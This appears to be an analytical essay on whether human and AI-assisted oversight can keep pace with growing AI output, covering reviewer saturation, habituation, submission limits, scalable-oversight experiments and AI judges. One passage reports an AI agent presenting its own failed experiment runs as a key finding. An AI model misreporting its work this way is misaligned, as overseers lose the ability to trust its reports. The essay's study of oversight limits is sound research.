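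Evidence from before generative AI supports part of this. Grinberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that 1% of the Twitter users they studied during the 2016 US election accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. Most people's exposure was low for reasons other than a shortage of false stories. But both studies identified false news by its publisher, so they would have missed much of what ordinary accounts posted.

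In a 2025 study of 91,452 misleading posts on X, Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that the AI-generated ones were significantly more likely to go viral than the others, even though they tended to come from smaller accounts. They were also slightly less believable and less harmful, and more often meant to entertain.

These findings are compatible because the 2025 study included only posts that Community Notes contributors had flagged, and people are unlikely to write a note about something nobody has seen. Most synthetic posts may reach almost no one while a few spread unusually widely. Researchers would need a random sample of all synthetic posts, including those with no views, to estimate the effect on exposure.

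If views are that concentrated, the number of false posts is a poor measure of how much checkers need to check. Suppose 30,000 false posts appear each day and 1% of them get 80% of the views. A team that can check 300 posts a day could cover most of the views, provided it knew in time which posts to check. X's note writers already rely on early signs, such as how quickly a post collects reposts and how many readers ask for a note. Someone with thousands of automated accounts could fake those signs and draw checkers away from the posts people are reading.

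Claims that few people see can still do serious harm. Cunliffe-Jones has developed a way for fact-checkers to choose claims by their likely consequences. They consider whether a claim creates a seriously false belief, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people are able and motivated to act. The number of believers needed depends on the harm. Swinging an election takes thousands, but in the "Pizzagate" case of 2016, one man attacked a Washington restaurant that was the subject of a conspiracy theory. A platform that directs its checks to the most-viewed posts would do well against harms that require many believers but could easily miss those that require only one.

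## What this means for supervising AI systems

Someone who uses an AI system to write code or summarise medical records, much like a Wikipedia patroller, has plenty of plausible material to check and limited time. Laws and company policies often assume that this person can keep up. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which includes noticing faults and overriding or stopping the system. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites similar expectations in the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and in guidelines that require a qualified person to check an output before it takes effect.

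Requiring human review is convenient for regulators because it suits almost any kind of output. They don't need to define a safe program or a good diagnosis if a programmer or doctor will judge each one, and they have someone to hold responsible afterwards. But Naito points out that the rules specify what reviewers must do, not how their capacity will keep up with the volume. Article 14 mentions automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answers too readily, but a reviewer who knows about the bias has no more time to check each output.

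### A reviewer with ten times as much code

If AI tools multiply each person's output by k and total checking time stays fixed, the time available to check each item falls to 1/k of what it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer has ten hours a week to check 20 code changes, which allows 30 minutes for each. A proper check takes 20 minutes, so the reviewer can check up to 30 changes a week and approves any beyond that unchecked. One change in ten contains a serious fault, and a proper check catches 80% of these faults.

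| Output (k) | Changes a week | Minutes available for each | Share properly checked | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 100% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | 75% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 6 | 30% | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 200 | 3 | 15% | 2.4 | 17.6 |

The reviewer reaches saturation when output has risen by half. Beyond that point, the reviewer still catches 2.4 faults a week but misses more and more as output grows. A manager who sees only the caught faults would think the team was coping. Naito calls review "nominal" once load persistently exceeds capacity, meaning that approvals continue as before but many are no longer evidence that anyone has checked the work properly.

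The reviewer could instead give every change a three-minute check. With output up tenfold, full checks catch only 12% of faults, so the short checks would be better if they caught more than that. Better AI would also help, but the share of faulty changes would have to drop from 10% to about 0.23% to keep missed faults at 0.4 a week. Rare faults are also easier to overlook, and Naito cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate.

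Reviewers have to respond to items as well as judge them, for example by explaining a rejection or writing a fix. Responding can take more work when the AI gets better, as curl's maintainers found when more of their bug reports turned out to be real. Software can do some of that work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* mentions that developers at Google used machine-generated edits to deal with 7.5% of reviewers' comments, though that figure predates today's coding agents.

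### Are reviewers looking less closely?

Open-source projects provide the best evidence on this because their reviews are public. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% had visible human involvement. More than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent rather than direct review.

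People approving their own agents' work probably account for much of this, as they do for agents' high merge rates. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* calculated rates for each project first, so that a few huge projects wouldn't dominate. The share of agents' changes merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for human changes. But a recorded review may have taken an afternoon or a single click.

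In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how closely people review agent-written code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, mostly during 2025, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, requests for changes halved and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The median time to a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because pull requests spent longer in a queue.

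Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, meaning that people stop looking carefully after a run of good experiences. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Agents' changes didn't get smaller either.

But better code would produce the same pattern. Developers updated all the main agents during 2025, and a reviewer who finds fewer faults writes fewer comments and approves more changes. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. They found that approvals rose with a reviewer's experience and not with the date, but the two are hard to separate because they increase together for any one reviewer. People may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. Even if habituation explains the whole change, a 22% drop in comments is far from a collapse.

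A company could settle the question for its own reviewers by planting known faults in some of the changes they see, then removing any they miss before release. If reviewers catch fewer planted faults as they gain experience, they are looking less carefully. If they catch as many as before while approving more changes, the code has probably improved. Naito recommends such audits, and Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals.

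*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the problem could become harder to reverse. Repeated requests for approval wear people down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. Overloaded reviewers can return to careful checking when the load drops, but only if they still remember how the system works. If they don't, reducing the load would not restore oversight, which is a form of hysteresis. Nobody has measured how quickly such skills fade or how long they take to rebuild.

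Rules can also encourage closer review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which projects that adopted AI policies had more disclosure of AI use and longer exchanges between reviewers and contributors. But projects that cared more about review may have been more likely to adopt policies in the first place.

### Limiting the flow without judging it

Naito shows that hiring more reviewers delays overload only briefly if load keeps growing by a constant percentage. With fixed capacity, load overtakes capacity after ln(s)/ln(1 + g) years, where s is the initial ratio of capacity to load and g is the yearly growth rate. Doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years if load grows 30% a year, and by one year if load doubles every year. Halving the growth rate from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time left.

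Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review. The design, called Flow-by-Flow, relies on things a computer can count rather than on a submission's quality, because people would use up scarce time judging quality, and an AI filter could make the errors that review is supposed to catch. For a patent application, the computer counts claims, pages and cited references, and divides each count by the usual number for the field. Multiplying the three ratios gives a score, with any ratio below 1 counted as 1 so that a short text can't make up for a huge list of claims. With equal weights, an application with twice the usual number of all three scores 8.

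Reviewers work a fixed number of hours a week and carry unfinished items over. Ordinary submissions join the queue directly. Anyone who exceeds an allowance, or sends something with a very high score, must also give up personal time for each extra submission. In Naito's example, that person waits for hours in an office that checks identity documents at the start and end. Naito doesn't recommend this version, which would be hardest on people who are disabled or live far away. The example shows that an institution could make mass submission burdensome without using reviewers' time or favouring whoever has the most money.

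In simulations where volume grew by 10–27% a year, load first exceeded capacity after a median of five years with extra supervision alone, and eight years with a submission limit and the score. When volume grew by 50–100% a year, the medians were at most two years and eight years, respectively. All these numbers depend on ranges that Naito assumed, and the design has never been tried.

The score is the weaker half of the proposal. Naito acknowledges that people would use AI to rewrite their submissions to suit the score. If the score's effect disappeared within about six years, the full design did better than extra supervision in fewer than half of the simulations. The limit on submissions per person is more robust, although people can pack more into each submission. When the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but covered just as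 much with them.

A limit also doesn't eliminate the excess. Ten years into the median simulation, half of all demand was still above capacity under the full design, compared with 82% under extra supervision alone. Naito argues that openly delaying or refusing the excess is better than pretending to review it. That seems right for patents, where a bad approval can cause years of trouble, but less convincing where delay itself does harm, as in an urgent court case.

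### Using AI to check AI

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems whose output is too plentiful or too difficult to check unaided. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the problem as how to reward the behaviour a developer wants during training when people can't efficiently judge that behaviour. If these methods work, they raise oversight capacity, and unlike hiring, they might keep raising it as AI improves.

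The simplest method is AI-assisted critique, in which a model points out possible faults and a person decides whether they are real. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people checking summaries found about 50% more flaws with a model's help. In a 2024 study of AI-written code, McAleese and colleagues found that evaluators preferred a model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it raised fewer false alarms than the model alone and caught about as many bugs.

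False alarms largely determine whether critique saves time. If a critic cut the 20-minute check in the earlier example to five minutes, the reviewer could handle 120 changes a week instead of 30, and output could rise sixfold before saturation. But if the critic also raised three false alarms per change, and each took five minutes to dismiss, every change would take 20 minutes again.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. The idea is that recognising a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out takes less skill than finding it. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. Accuracy rose from 60% with no help to 88% after a debate for human judges, and from 48% to 76% for AI judges. Some of that gain must come from hearing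 what the story contains.

A weaker AI system can also supervise a stronger one. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, far above its supervisor but below what it could do with correct labels. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to the judgment a supervisor needs.

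In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues studied more directly whether oversight can keep pace. They had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games and rated the models on a scale like the one used in chess. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead, the overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in a game of hidden identities, 10.0% at finding malicious code and 9.4% in a war game. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%, so debate gave the overseer a real advantage, while the code and war games gave almost none.

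All of these experiments used models that are now old, and both the checkers and the systems they check have since improved. The results still suggest that oversight can keep pace on some tasks while falling behind on others, so a single figure for how well it works would be misleading.

Naito objects that if a person is responsible for the result, someone must check the AI checker too, which brings back the original bottleneck. Sampling partly solves this. If an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen outputs that an AI checker has passed and finds no faults, the fault rate among passed outputs is below 1% with 95% confidence. That holds whether the checker passed 30,000 outputs or 30 million, so the auditor's work needn't grow with the volume. But the auditor must be able to recognise a fault, and the sample must represent what the system is doing now.

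### Can AI judge research?

Research proposals are a hard test for AI judges because there is no quick way to find out who was right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and score them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly and the two scores differed by at least two points out of five, which should be relatively clear cases. Another researcher would score the same proposal higher an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

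With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance. It scored 69% on pairs written for different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models also had few resources. More time might improve both, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. But skill at other work doesn't seem to be enough, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite being among the best on general tests of AI agents.

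Training a judge for the specific task seems to help. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that general-purpose judges performed close to chance when predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. Small models trained on scientists' ratings did about 14 percentage points better on average, exceeding the 61% rate at which scientists agreed with each other.

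Passing 61% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model could do it just by learning the majority view. If each scientist matches that view 73% of the time and their errors are independent, two scientists will agree about 61% of the time, but a model that had learned the majority view perfectly would agree with each of them 73% of the time. Such a model could be a useful filter, but it would reproduce the majority's mistakes, including any prejudice against unusual ideas.

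Many AI judges are also too generous. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B passed every proposal that experts considered sound, but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. When a prompt told it to be harsher, it caught 55.6%, but it also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. This model is old, but the result shows that instructions alone can greatly change an AI judge's verdicts. A supervisor would need to test the judge on known good and bad examples before relying on it.

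A model can also be biased towards its own work when it acts as the judge. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more capable models were no less biased in this way, and sometimes more so. Using a different company's model as the judge may reduce this bias, though models with similar training may still favour similar outputs.

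In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from the previous round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with limits so tight that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person had to check the setup to find the mistake, because the write-up alone made the failures look like an interesting result.

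On the other hand, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If AI becomes this reliable at more and more tasks, people could spend their time checking only the rest. Reviewers' workload would then depend on the amount of unreliable output rather than the total amount.

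### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check AI output without relying on anyone's taste. In a language such as Lean, an author writes each step of a proof in a form that a small, well-tested program can verify. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows, regardless of the proof's length or author. Checking more proofs therefore requires more computing time instead of more referees.

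Computer verification can replace human checking of proofs, as it did for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales submitted a proof in 1998 that relied on extensive computer calculations. After several years, a panel of twelve referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all of it. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to write a version that a computer could verify. AI can now do much of the work of translating proofs into this form, so the slowest step is getting faster.

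People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, because a perfect proof of a slightly wrong statement is easy to mistake for a proof of the right one. But the statement may take up a page when the proof takes up a thousand, so people can check far more output this way than by reviewing every line. The same approach can work for software when programmers write down exactly what a program must do and a computer proves that the code does it. Many programs have no such description, and some requirements, such as being useful to customers, are hard to express in a formal language like Lean.

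Understanding doesn't scale this way. Mathematicians read a proof to learn why a result is true and what else the method might solve, and they can't learn either from a computer's confirmation that the proof is correct. Suppose a field has 50 experts who can each absorb one major proof a month. If AI produces 500 correct proofs in a month, the experts won't understand 450 of them that month, even though none contains an error. Nee and colleagues list attention and choosing worthwhile results as constraints alongside verification. They found that listings in arXiv's mathematics section rose by 33.5% in the first eight months of 2026, about 12% more than trends in other fields would predict. They suggest that AI is especially productive where people can check its results. Most of those papers have no computer-checked proof, so much of the extra work also falls on referees.

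### Where the comparison with wikis and journals breaks down

Like editors and moderators, people who supervise AI have too little time, and when they are overloaded they rely on proxies for quality, such as a tidy explanation or passing tests. An AI system can easily produce both even when the code change is not a good one.

The biggest difference is that a company can slow down its own AI systems, whereas Wikipedia can't limit how many articles people write. The company can let an agent start a new task only after a reviewer has finished with an old one, much as curl limits each contributor to two open pull requests. The work awaiting review then can't exceed reviewers' capacity for long. Naito excludes similar cases from the argument about overload, such as a hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis, because the hospital controls its caseload. But a company that has paid for fast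 agents won't want them to wait for people, particularly if its competitors' agents don't. Like Wikipedia, a patent office or court that receives other people's AI output can't slow the agents down.

Errors from AI systems can also be easier to correct in bulk. If the same model made the same mistake in a thousand files, one search may find them all, whereas mistakes by a thousand Wikipedia editors have to be corrected one by one. But if a developer trains a model on reviewers' approvals, each bad output they approve can make similar outputs more likely. This effect resembles the copying term in the error-stock model, and its strength is unknown. Carefully checking a sample of approvals before training on them would weaken it.

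Finally, a single missed error may matter more than average quality. An encyclopedia with a few more mistakes is still useful, and someone can fix them later, but an AI agent that deletes a company's records or sends a large payment to the wrong account may do permanent damage.

Suppose one change in 100,000 would cause a disaster, a company makes 1,000 changes a day, and reviewers catch 95% of the dangerous ones. They would miss one about every five and a half years. If output rose tenfold and reviewers caught only half, they would miss about 18 a year. Even then, 99.9995% of changes would be free of such a fault after review, so a measure of average quality would barely move. Random audits wouldn't help much either, because it would take about 300,000 clean samples to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000. For risks this rare, it makes more sense to identify irreversible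 actions and reserve people's time for those.
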